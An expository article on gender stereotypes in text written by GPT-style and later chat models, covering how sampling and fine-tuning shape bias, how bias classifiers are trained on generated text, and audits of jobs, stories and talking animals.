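# Gender stereotypes in text written by GPT-style language models, and the use of that text to train bias classifiers

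## How a language model produces stereotypes and how a bias classifier is trained

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series write text by continuing or answering what a user gives them, and that text often treats women and men differently. In a story about a hospital, for example, the surgeon may be a man and the nurse a woman even though the user didn't specify their genders. Some researchers study such text to find out how biased the models are. Others use it to train a detector, a classifier that labels or scores new text for gender bias. Soundararajan and Delany (2024) did both. They had four models write sentences about men and women, analysed the sentences for bias, trained a stereotype detector on them, and then measured the detector's own gender bias.

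There was reason to check the detector, because it learned what counts as bias only from its training examples. If a language model wrote those examples, the detector may have learned to recognise bias in general, or only bias as that model writes it. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart, partly because of how the model generates text.

### From the next word to a stereotype

Given some text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The added tokens are called the continuation. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women"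 and 5% to "men", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text, most of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text becomes a little more probable each time. The model can learn a stereotype without anyone deliberately adding it. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the training text, a model that predicts that text well will tend to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she".

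In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender stereotypes from a language model's training text to its output. They used OLMo 7B, whose training text, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, "homemaker" most of all (84.8%). They then had the model continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted again. The gender skew in the output correlated closely with the skew in the training text, and was larger. On a scale where 0 means an even split between the genders and 0.5 means that only one appears, the average occupation scored 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the model's continuations. This is a correlation in one fairly small model, and nobody retrained it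 on altered text to see whether the output would change. Still, the training text seems the most likely source of the pattern.

A model trained this way reflects people's beliefs about jobs more closely than it reflects who holds them. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), Kotek, Dockum and Sun gave four models of that year ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The models were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male one when it was "he". Their choices were closer to people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems than to US employment statistics.

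### Sampling and temperature

A decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text by choosing each token, and this method can strengthen or weaken a stereotype without any change to the model.

The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It gives the same continuation every time, and usually a dull one. Most systems instead draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after reshaping them with a setting called temperature. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

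$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The nurse picked up": "her" with a probability of 60%, "his" with 30% and "the" with 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 47%, 33% and 19%. The odds of "her" against "his" are two to one at a temperature of 1, four to one at 0.5 and about 1.4 to one at 2. Greedy decoding writes "her" every time, so a moderate preference in the model becomes a uniform pattern in the text.

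Studies disagree about how much decoding settings affect measured bias. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that the choice of settings can lead to dramatically different conclusions about bias, and that greedy decoding produced disproportionately high bias ratios for GPT-2. Thaler and colleagues tried four settings on OLMo and found that setting and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a female protagonist in 78.6% of stories at temperature 1 and only slightly more, 81.7%, under greedy decoding. The model's lean probably differs a good deal from prompt to prompt, because if one word decided the protagonist's gender with the same odds in every prompt, greedy decoding would have produced a woman every time. *Failure of contextual invariance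 in large language models* (2026) found that in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, when no earlier pronoun primed the answer, the link between pronoun choice and cultural stereotypes weakened at higher temperatures, which is the direction the formula predicts.

Any study should therefore report the temperature in its methods section, but there is no fixed correction for its effect. Users can no longer set it in some models, including GPT-5.

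### Base models and chat models

A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It continues a question with more text instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions.

Developers turn a base model into a chat model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the same training on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the model to make answers with high predicted ranks more probable. Both steps shift the base model's existing probabilities.

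Fine-tuning can greatly change how a model represents gender. The two fine-tuned versions of OLMo wrote about women far more often than the base model did, and the version with preference training over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the extra training data may explain this, since it was less male than Dolma. Gendered words in the supervised examples split 61 to 39. But the base model was given unfinished statements to continue and the fine-tuned versions were given questions, so the prompts differed as well as the models. Most comparisons of base and chat models have this problem, because base models respond poorly to questions.

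Chat training also affects how useful a model is as a generator, the model that writes the text for a dataset. For *From Measurement Instruments to Data*, Birkenmaier, Roth and Sen (2024) wanted sexist tweets as training examples, but the standard chat version of Llama 3 refused to write any, so they had to switch to an uncensored version.

### What "gender bias" in a text can mean

Researchers use the phrase "gender bias" for at least three properties of a text: how often women and men appear, what roles and traits the text gives them, and how favourably it presents them, which some studies call regard. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates the corresponding harms into under-representation, stereotyping and denigration.

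An invented pair of sentences shows how they come apart:

> Helen, the kindest nurse on the ward, remembered every patient's birthday. Mark, the finest surgeon on the ward, decided who went first.

A reader who looks for stereotyped roles will object to this text because the woman is kind and the man decides, even though it includes one of each and presents both favourably. If Mark were a bully who decides who goes first, the text would present him less favourably but contain the same stereotype.

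The same thing happens in real output. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair of ChatGPT reference letters that praise both students warmly, but call Kelly a "well-liked member" of her community and Joseph a "natural leader". A program that scores only positive tone would detect little bias in them. The fine-tuned OLMo models wrote many more women into nearly every occupation than the base model did, but manual trades still had the lowest share of women. Counting women would therefore show a great improvement, even though the old ranking of occupations partly remained.

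Researchers can count words to measure separately how often a text mentions each gender and which roles it links to each. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, scores "demographic representation" and "stereotypical associations" independently. In its worked example, four short generated sentences contain five male words and two female ones; in the sentences that mention a mathematician, the ratio is three to one. Favourability is harder to count because it depends on how readers interpret a whole sentence, so researchers tend to use a trained detector for it.

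### How a detector is built and scored

Most detectors in this literature start from a network such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, which makes it good at representing the meaning of a complete sentence, though it does not write text. To build a detector, researchers add a small final layer that gives one score per label, such as "biased" and "unbiased". They then fine-tune the network by feeding in a labelled example, comparing the scores with the label, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating these steps with the next example.

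The labelled set can be small because the network already encodes a lot about English. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, fine-tuned BERT on 212 sentences. Birkenmaier and colleagues used 1,938 posts with RoBERTa, a closely related model.

A network of this size can memorise a few hundred sentences, so its score on the training examples means little. Researchers therefore hold some examples back, commonly splitting the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. Sheng and colleagues used 212, 60 and 30 sentences respectively. A score based on 30 sentences is imprecise, because each sentence changes it by over three percentage points.

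The plainest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the detector labels correctly. It misleads when one label is rare. The sexism dataset that Birkenmaier and colleagues started from holds 1,269 sexist posts and 11,484 others. A useless detector that calls every post harmless would be right 90% of the time. For this reason many studies report macro-F1. For each label, one first computes precision $P$ (of the examples that received this label, the share that deserved it) and recall $R$ (of the examples that deserved it, the share that received it), and combines them:

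$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 averages these values over the labels, giving each label equal weight however rare it is. The useless detector scores about 0.95 for "not sexist" and 0 for "sexist", so its macro-F1 is 0.47, a much fairer measure of its performance. Birkenmaier and colleagues also removed the imbalance by training and testing on equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist examples.

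A high test score does not mean the labels are correct. If the same generator wrote the training and test examples from the same prompts, any quirk that marks its "biased" texts will appear in both sets, and the detector can score well by spotting that quirk. A same-source test therefore shows that the detector has learned a consistent pattern, but not which one. An out-of-domain test, which uses text from elsewhere, is more informative. Birkenmaier and colleagues ran theirs on four other collections of sexist and harmless text.

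### Why researchers turned to generated text

Despite that risk, detectors are trained on text from models, mainly because good human data is scarce. *Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023) explains that biased sentences are sparse in ordinary text, many are too subtle for a keyword search to find, and people who label them disagree because their experiences differ. All this makes labelling expensive. *Explaining Matters* (2025) reports similar problems with EDOS, which it describes as the largest well-curated dataset for sexism detection. Even EDOS has severely unbalanced categories, so the paper adds generated examples to the small ones.

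The older way around the shortage was to write templates, such as "She is a [occupation]", and fill the slot from a list. Templates are easy to produce and consistent, but they don't read like natural writing, so a detector trained on them is poorly prepared for real prose. They are also unreliable for testing language models. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) found that bias results depended heavily on the template's wording.

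A language model can generate as many fluent sentences as a researcher wants, on any subject. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, compares GPT-3 with human annotators as a source of 3,000 examples for a sentiment task. GPT-3 produced the examples far faster and more cheaply, but the resulting classifier was slightly less accurate. Sentiment is an easier case than sexism, though, because people agree fairly well on whether a film review is positive but much less on whether a sentence is sexist.

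Fluent models can still write unnatural sentences. In early rounds with GPT-3.5, Hada and colleagues found that about 40% of the output forced in bias at the expense of sense. Given a sentence about an item packed in bubble wrap, the model generated the explanation that "the woman had delicate hands". The researchers had to choose their starting sentences and examples carefully to get subtler output.

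### Three ways to get the labels

Text alone trains nothing; each example needs a label, and studies differ most in where they get it.

**People label what the model wrote.** The researcher gives the model an opening, collects the continuations and has people judge them. In an invented example, the opening is "The new head teacher was known for" and the model continues "losing her temper with the younger staff". Two readers out of three mark the sentence as unfavourable to her, and that majority judgement becomes the label. Sheng and colleagues worked this way with GPT-2 and a second model. They had three people judge each sentence and replaced the words naming the group with a neutral placeholder, so that the readers' own attitudes to the group would affect the result less. With this method, the readers set the standard of bias. It is also the slowest method, and much of the saving that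 made generated text attractive is lost.

**The instruction serves as the label.** The researcher asks for a biased text and labels whatever the model returns as biased. Suppose the request is for a gender-biased story about a bakery. The model writes that Rosa ices the cakes while her brother handles the money, "since numbers were never her thing", and the story is labeled biased. A harmless story about two siblings who share the work would have received the same label. Alsharabi states in *The Bias Within* that the correct answer for each story is the kind of story GPT-3.5 was told to write. Birkenmaier and colleagues likewise took their labels for synthetic tweets from the prompt. Labeling this way costs nothing, and it is the purest case of a detector learning what a generator produces when asked for bias, because no person judges the text after the prompt is written.

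Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built a dataset of 3,724 sentences by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase sentences from real biographies. It rewrote each sentence once in agentic language, which presents a person as leading and deciding, and once in communal language, which presents a person as warm and helpful. For example, the invented sentence "Ortiz worked at the museum for ten years" might become "Ortiz ran the museum for ten years and set its course" in the agentic version and "Ortiz spent ten years at the museum helping colleagues and making visitors feel at home" in the communal one. Two native speakers then relabelled every sentence and flagged the ambiguous ones for removal. The final label was the majority among the two speakers' labels and the style originally requested from GPT-3.5.

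The pairing helps because both versions concern the same person and the same job, so a detector has to use the wording and cannot succeed by learning that texts about museums are communal or that texts about men are agentic. But a single model writes both versions, and if GPT-3.5 repeats a few stock phrases when prompted for leadership, the detector may learn mostly those phrases.

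## What GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote about women and men

The first large studies of gender in model-written text looked at base models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Researchers usually gave the model the same few openings hundreds or thousands of times and counted the jobs, pronouns and adjectives in the continuations.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, a male word was more likely to come next than a female one. The average of $\log \frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}$ over all occupations was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were about three times as probable as female ones for a typical occupation. Adding "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", lowered the average to −2.14,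 a ratio of more than eight to one. With "incompetent" instead, the average was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

They also sampled 800 continuations for each of several openings, such as "She was very", and listed the adjectives that leaned most towards one gender. The female list included "beautiful" (158 times) and "gorgeous" (28 times). The male list, which included "large", "lazy" and "fantastic", had no such theme, and none of its words appeared very often.

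### The jobs in 396,000 completions

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) made the largest count, in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*. They chose the smallest version of GPT-2 because it was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and they kept its default settings because most users would do the same.

The researchers generated 7,000 completions for each of two basic openings, "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". Other openings added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation ("The Buddhist man works as a"), and another set used 200 first names from five regions of the world. The researchers then searched each completion with a program that recognises job titles. They dropped the sentences in which it found none, which were 10.6% of those about "the man" or "the woman" and 19.6% of those with names. They counted a sentence with two jobs twice,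 merged near-duplicate titles such as "nurse" and "nurse practitioner", and ignored very rare jobs.

The jobs generated for women were less varied than those for men. Eight jobs made up half of the results for women and 43 made up 90%, compared with 16 and 66 for men. Over 90% of the software engineers were men. Only writers, reporters and sales representatives were split almost evenly between women and men.

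Some of this concentration exists in the real labour market, so Kirk and colleagues compared the results with US statistics for 2019. The five jobs GPT-2 most often gave women (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) accounted for 41% of the women in its text. In the real workforce, the five most common jobs for women accounted for 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. GPT-2 exaggerated the concentration for both genders, but more for women.

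GPT-2 generally made the split between women and men within a job more equal than it really is. In occupations where fewer than a quarter of real workers are women, its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high. In occupations where more than three quarters are women, it was 6.5 points too low. Exceptions included bus drivers, where GPT-2's share of women was too low, and social workers, where it was too high.

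An invented example shows how these two results can both be true. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 women and 4 out of 1,000 men are actually nurses, so 91% of the nurses are women. A model then describes 110 of the women and 20 of the men as nurses. This nearly triples the share of women who are nurses, but lowers the share of nurses who are women to 85%.

The drift towards parity also depends on how the researchers asked. By Bayes' rule,

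$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{job})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{job})}=\frac{P(\text{job}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{job}\mid\text{man})}\times\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}$$

Kirk and colleagues stated the gender in the opening, so GPT-2 supplied only the first factor on the right. They took the second from the US workforce, which has nearly equal numbers of women and men. When the opening states the job instead, as in the GPT-3 test, the model supplies both factors, including any general tendency to write about men. This may partly explain why Thaler and colleagues, who also started from the job, found that OLMo exaggerated the skew in its training text.

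Kirk and colleagues suggest that the internet may over-report exceptions because a male nurse or a female plumber is more likely to get an article. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

The other details in the prompts affected the jobs less than gender did. In statistical models predicting each job, adding "woman" improved the fit by about 3.3 percentage points on average, and adding its combinations with ethnicity, religion and other attributes improved it by another 0.4. First names also changed the jobs less than explicit labels did. One odd effect of the labels was that GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk, probably because people rarely write "the Buddhist man" unless the sentence is about his religion.

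### How sampling exaggerates a preference

All these counts depend on the decoding settings. Suppose a model has only two possible next words after "The engineer said that", and gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. At a temperature of 1, about 600 of 1,000 continuations will have "he". A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities (0.36 and 0.16) and divides each by their sum (0.52), which gives 69% and 31%. Under greedy decoding, all 1,000 continuations have "he". A researcher who sees only the text could therefore report that the same model leans slightly towards men, leans clearly towards them or never mentions women.

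At the same temperature of 0.5, a 90/10 choice becomes 99/1, so an already stereotyped job can look almost completely segregated.

The GPT-2 study included a small check of this kind, with 1,000 sentences per gender at each temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a single job accounted for at least 95% of the results for each gender. At the default of 1, reaching 95% took roughly 80 to 100 jobs. In this smaller sample, women did not clearly have fewer jobs than men at the default setting, so the check is much more informative about variety than about the gap between the genders.

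Raising the temperature narrowed the gender gap in favourability but made text about both men and women more negative. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to find GPT-2 completions with negative regard. As they raised the temperature, the negative share rose from 26.6% to 32.9% for men and from 15.6% to 28.1% for women. The gap shrank from 11 points to about 5 only because the negative share rose faster for women, so reporting the gap alone would have made this look like an improvement.

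The choice of scoring program can also reverse a result. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, one sentiment program scored GPT-2's text about women as slightly more positive than its text about men (a ratio of 1.03), and another scored it as slightly less positive (0.94). A toxicity program gave a near-maximum score to a sentence in which a bride is raped. The sentence is disturbing but does not insult her, so a program that counts it as toxicity "towards women" is measuring something other than contempt.

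### Senior men and junior women

Two people with the same job title can differ in rank. In *Towards Understanding Gender-Seniority Compound Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Honnavalli, Parekh and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-2 associates women with junior rank. They used openings such as "The senator is", "The junior senator is" and "The senior senator is", and did the same with ranks of professor. Each set had ten openings, and they ran each opening 50 times at a temperature of 1. People then read the continuations and marked the gender of the subject. The real-world gender shares used for comparison come from the 2020 US Senate and a survey of computer science departments.

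| Opening names a | Women in reality | Women in GPT-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Junior senator | 30.0% | 23.5% |
| Senior senator | 22.0% | 15.1% |
| Professor | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Assistant professor | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| Associate professor | 22.6% | 34.1% |

Honnavalli and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 amplifies the link between women and junior rank. The results for professors support this, because the share of women hardly differs between real assistant professors and the more senior associate professors but differs by 8.3 points in GPT-2's text. The results for senators don't support it very well. GPT-2 wrote too few women at both ranks, but the gap between the ranks was 8.4 points in its text and 8 points in the actual Senate. The shortfalls of women were also not statistically significant when the rank was stated.

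GPT-2 underrepresented women among "professors" and greatly overrepresented them among "assistant professors". One possible reason is that the word "assistant" also appears in the titles of many jobs that women hold, but the study did not test this.

A second experiment measured perplexity on real sentences about professors instead of sampling text. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Replacing a man's name and pronouns with a woman's raised perplexity by almost 7 points at either rank. The opposite swap made no significant difference.

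### GPT-3's stories

*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) examined whole stories, which can show much more about a character than the job that fits in a ten-word completion. The prompts were sentences from 402 contemporary works of fiction that each introduced a main character and contained no gendered pronouns. GPT-3 continued each one five times at a temperature of 0.9, which exaggerates the model's preferences only slightly (a 60/40 choice becomes 61/39). Lucy and Bamman compared these stories with the passages that followed the same sentences in the books.

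Male characters outnumbered female ones in GPT-3's stories, as they did in the books. Each character's gender was inferred mostly from pronouns, or from titles or first names when there were no pronouns.

Differences between GPT-3's stories about women and men could come from the novels that supplied the openings, which may have introduced women in kitchens and men in battles. To rule this out, Lucy and Bamman looked for openings that GPT-3 had continued with "she" in one story and "he" in another. They paired such stories at random and excluded characters whose names gave away their gender, which left 7,334 paired stories.

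They compared content with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. Across all stories, the family topic took up 1.4 percentage points more of the stories with female main characters, and 0.7 points more in the matched stories. Politics took up 0.8 points more of the stories with male main characters, and 0.3 points more after matching. Much of the difference in these two topics therefore came from the openings. The differences for appearance (0.7 points, then 0.6) and war (0.8, then 0.6) mostly remained after matching. All of these are small shifts in the average story.

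Matching does not establish what caused the differences. GPT-3 wrote the pronoun as part of the story, perhaps sometimes after the plot was under way. If a character had already joined an army when the first "he" appeared, the topic may have led to the gender rather than the reverse.

Lucy and Bamman also collected the verbs and adjectives attached to each main character, and measured how close their meanings were to lists of words for appearance, intellect and power. The power score contrasted words such as "strong" and "dominant" with words such as "weak" and "afraid". Female characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power than male characters, and both differences held in the matched stories. Female characters also scored higher on intellect, but that difference was no longer significant after matching. The gaps between female and male characters were about as large in the books.

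A further experiment tested whether users could avoid the stereotype by changing a story's opening. Openings with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret" or "critique", produced characters with higher intellect scores. Openings with high-power verbs did not similarly raise power scores. Non-male characters introduced with these verbs still had lower power scores, on average, than male characters overall.

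Lucy and Bamman worry that such stories reinforce stereotypes in readers. That may well be true, but they didn't measure the stories' effect on readers. The job counts don't measure this effect either. A single completion about a waitress is unremarkable, and the pattern appears only across thousands of texts that no single user will see together.

### Sentences without gendered words

The obvious explanation is that models copy word pairs such as "nurse" and "she" from their training text. If that were the only cause, the preference should disappear in sentences whose words have no such associations. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on 28 models, including GPT-J, Llama 2 and OLMo, in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*

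They first measured how strongly each word is linked to a gender in the Pile, a large public training set, by counting how often it appears within a few words of "she" or "he". Their score for a word $w$ works out as

$$\delta(w) = \log\frac{p(w,\text{she})}{p(w,\text{he})} - \log\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

A word's score is zero if the word appears with "she" and "he" in the same ratio as the two pronouns appear in the text overall. The researchers picked 500 words with scores near zero, had GPT-3.5 write short sentences using them, and made a "he" and a "she" version of each sentence. They then removed every pair that contained a strongly gendered word. A typical remaining sentence is "We appreciate that he's here." Six computer scientists read samples and judged about 97% of the sentences neutral.

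A model passed a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, which allows a split of up to about 62/38. On the shortest sentences, the models passed only 9% to 41% of pairs. Tightening the limit on gendered words changed these scores by less than two percentage points. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

So copied word pairs cannot be the whole explanation. This argument has a gap, however, because the score corrects for how common each pronoun is. A "neutral" word can still appear with "he" more often than with "she" if "he" is more common overall, and a model that had learned only this would favour "he" everywhere. That could partly explain why, after the same filtering, every model leaned male by a wide margin on two older sets of test sentences. But it can't explain the results on the new sentences, where MPT-30B favoured the female version far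 more often than the male one and OPT-6.7B did the reverse.

Training text could still be the source of these preferences, through longer phrases or differences between the models' training sets, which a count of nearby words in the Pile would miss. Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences that produced a preference. For occupations, the correlation that Thaler and colleagues found in OLMo is good evidence that training text matters, but it doesn't explain why a model would prefer one pronoun in a sentence whose content isn't associated with either gender.

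### Later base models

Not every base model shares GPT-3's male lean. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write about workers without specifying their gender in the prompt. For nearly all 84 occupations, the base model wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would predict. Chat training increased this further. Similarly, *Experimental Narratives*, a 2023 comparison of human and AI storytelling, found more female than male characters in stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

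The order of the occupations changed much less, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women and secretaries and nurses the most likely. The cause of the shift is unclear. In the text used for the first stage of chat training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and the sentences that mentioned the tested occupations were mostly about men.

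## What chat models write in stories and other open-ended tasks

Chat models write far more women into some kinds of text than early base models did, and almost none into others. Researchers who audit them usually ask for a story or a description without specifying gender, then count how often each gender appears. Much of the apparent disagreement among results published between 2024 and 2026 comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to write.

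### Stories about people with named jobs

*Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) describes what GPT-3.5 wrote when asked for a day in the life of someone in each of 66 professions. Of the 1,782 main characters, 1,171 were women. People in an earlier study had rated half of these professions as typically female and half as typically male, so a model that copied their stereotypes would have written about equal numbers of women and men.

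Nearly all the typically female professions had only women in them. Among the typically male professions, carpenters, butchers and computer programmers stayed male, while pilots, bankers and professors were roughly half women. Doctors, lawyers, astronauts and research scientists were women in at least 80% of the stories.

A larger audit, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), found a similar lean in ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four Gemini models (versions 1.5 and 2.0), three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers asked for the opening and setting of a story and the full name of its main character, who had one of 106 occupations. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, in separate conversations and at its default settings. A program guessed each character's gender from the name, and it was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers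 checked by hand.

Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did so in only 5. The median share of men across occupations was below 20% in every model, compared with 47.3% in US labour statistics for the same occupations.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male and compared each model's ranking with two others. One came from the labour statistics, and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of occupations. If two rankings agree on which occupation is more male in $C$ pairs and disagree in $D$ pairs, then, leaving ties aside,

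$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

All ten models were closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. Gemma 2 27B agreed with the ratings on about 86% of pairs (tau = 0.72) and with the statistics on about 81% (tau = 0.62). GPT-4o agreed with the ratings on about 78% of pairs (tau = 0.57) and with the statistics on about 77% (tau = 0.54).

The order of the occupations is clearly stereotyped, but the claim that it follows stereotypes *more* than reality rests on small differences. Some of the difference may also come from the statistics, which often give one figure for several jobs. Writers and authors, for example, share a figure but have separate stereotype ratings, so the ratings can match a model's ranking in finer detail. Still, the difference is in the same direction for all ten models, and Kotek and colleagues got the same result with ambiguous pronouns in 2023.

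It may seem odd that a model can write so many women and keep the stereotyped order. A simple formula shows how the two fit together. Let $s$ be how strongly people associate a job with women, with 0 for a neutral job. Suppose the odds that a model makes the character a woman follow

$$\log\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} = a + b\,s$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the stereotype and $a$ is a lean towards women or men that applies equally to every job. Suppose a model writes 10% women among carpenters, 50% among journalists and 90% among nurses. If an increase in $a$ multiplies the odds of a woman by four in every job, the shares become 31%, 80% and 97%, so there are many more women but the jobs stay in the same order.

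The formula oversimplifies GPT-3.5's behaviour, because the typically male professions in Spillner's study shifted by different amounts. Most high-status professions moved a long way towards women, while manual trades hardly moved.

### Children's stories with no hero specified

Simple children's stories written by chat models usually lean towards men and boys. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 such stories for *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. The stories came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For 28,668 of them, the prompt asked only for a short story that a child could understand.

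The researchers counted gendered words and first names in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. This gender gap is 0 if the shares are equal and 1 if every gendered word is male. With no further instructions, GPT-4o had an average gap of 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words were male. GPT-4o mini had a gap of 0.47, and the two larger DeepSeek models had gaps of 0.43 and 0.39. Only the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, used more female words than male ones, by a slight margin (−0.06), and people rated its stories the worst written.

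This measure includes side characters as well as heroes, and every repeated "he" adds to the male share. The temperature was 0.7, which probably exaggerated the lean (a 66/34 choice becomes about 72/28). Even so, a male majority in four out of five models is very different from what Chen and colleagues found, and two of the models were the same in both studies.

For other stories, the prompt named a trait that psychologists have linked to a gender stereotype, such as assertiveness or empathy. Naming any one trait reduced the gap in the four models that leaned male. In GPT-4o, the gap fell from 0.43 to 0.28.

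It is less clear how much each kind of trait changed the gap. For the largest DeepSeek model, the reported shifts imply a gap of 0.16 with female-stereotyped traits and 0.53 with male-stereotyped ones. But the reported average over all stories with one trait is 0.15, lower than both, and the few neutral traits in the set could hardly lower it that much. The contrast between the two kinds of trait doesn't depend on the disputed baseline. In all five models, male-stereotyped traits produced more male stories than female-stereotyped traits did. The difference was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for the smallest model.

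### Talking animals

When the hero of a story is an animal, chat models almost never make it female. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to write up to three sentences continuing the line "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They used seven animals, four places and up to three temperatures per model, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. The researchers compared the results with 1,327 continuations by people, mostly readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who had done almost the same task in an earlier survey.

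| Writer | Male | Female | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |

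Overall, 2.2% of the models' animals were female and 40.6% were male. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. That comparison is a little unfair, because people wrote only river stories, and in those stories 2.8% of the models' animals were female. For river stories alone, the ratio is a bit under five. Changing the temperature made little difference.

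The paper's title refers to its main argument, that models do harm when they write "it" to avoid gender, because this removes female characters and leaves the male ones in place. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) quotes Walsh's hypothesis that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. Walsh adds that most of these models are proprietary, so others can only test them from the outside.

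Some of the numbers support this argument. People made cats female more often than any other animal (16.3%), and the models differed most from people in how they gendered cats. In the river stories, the models gave 88.6% of cats no gender, compared with 52.7% in the human stories. The models usually made dogs male, and they gave dogs a gender more often than people did.

The comparison between models doesn't support the idea that neutral wording is what removes female animals. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used neutral wording least, yet fewer than 2% of their animals were female. OLMo 3 used it most, and when its animals had a gender, they were female almost as often as in text written by people. The main problem in GPT-5.1 is a very strong bias toward "he", which neutral wording would, if anything, make less visible.

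### Why the same model gives opposite results

All three audits tested GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain why their results disagree. In its stories about named jobs, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. In its children's stories with no hero specified, about 72% of gendered words were male. Among its talking animals, males outnumbered females by fourteen to one. The prompts must explain most of these differences, although the audits also used different measures. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which nearly always implies a gender, whereas the animal prompt let the model avoid gender.

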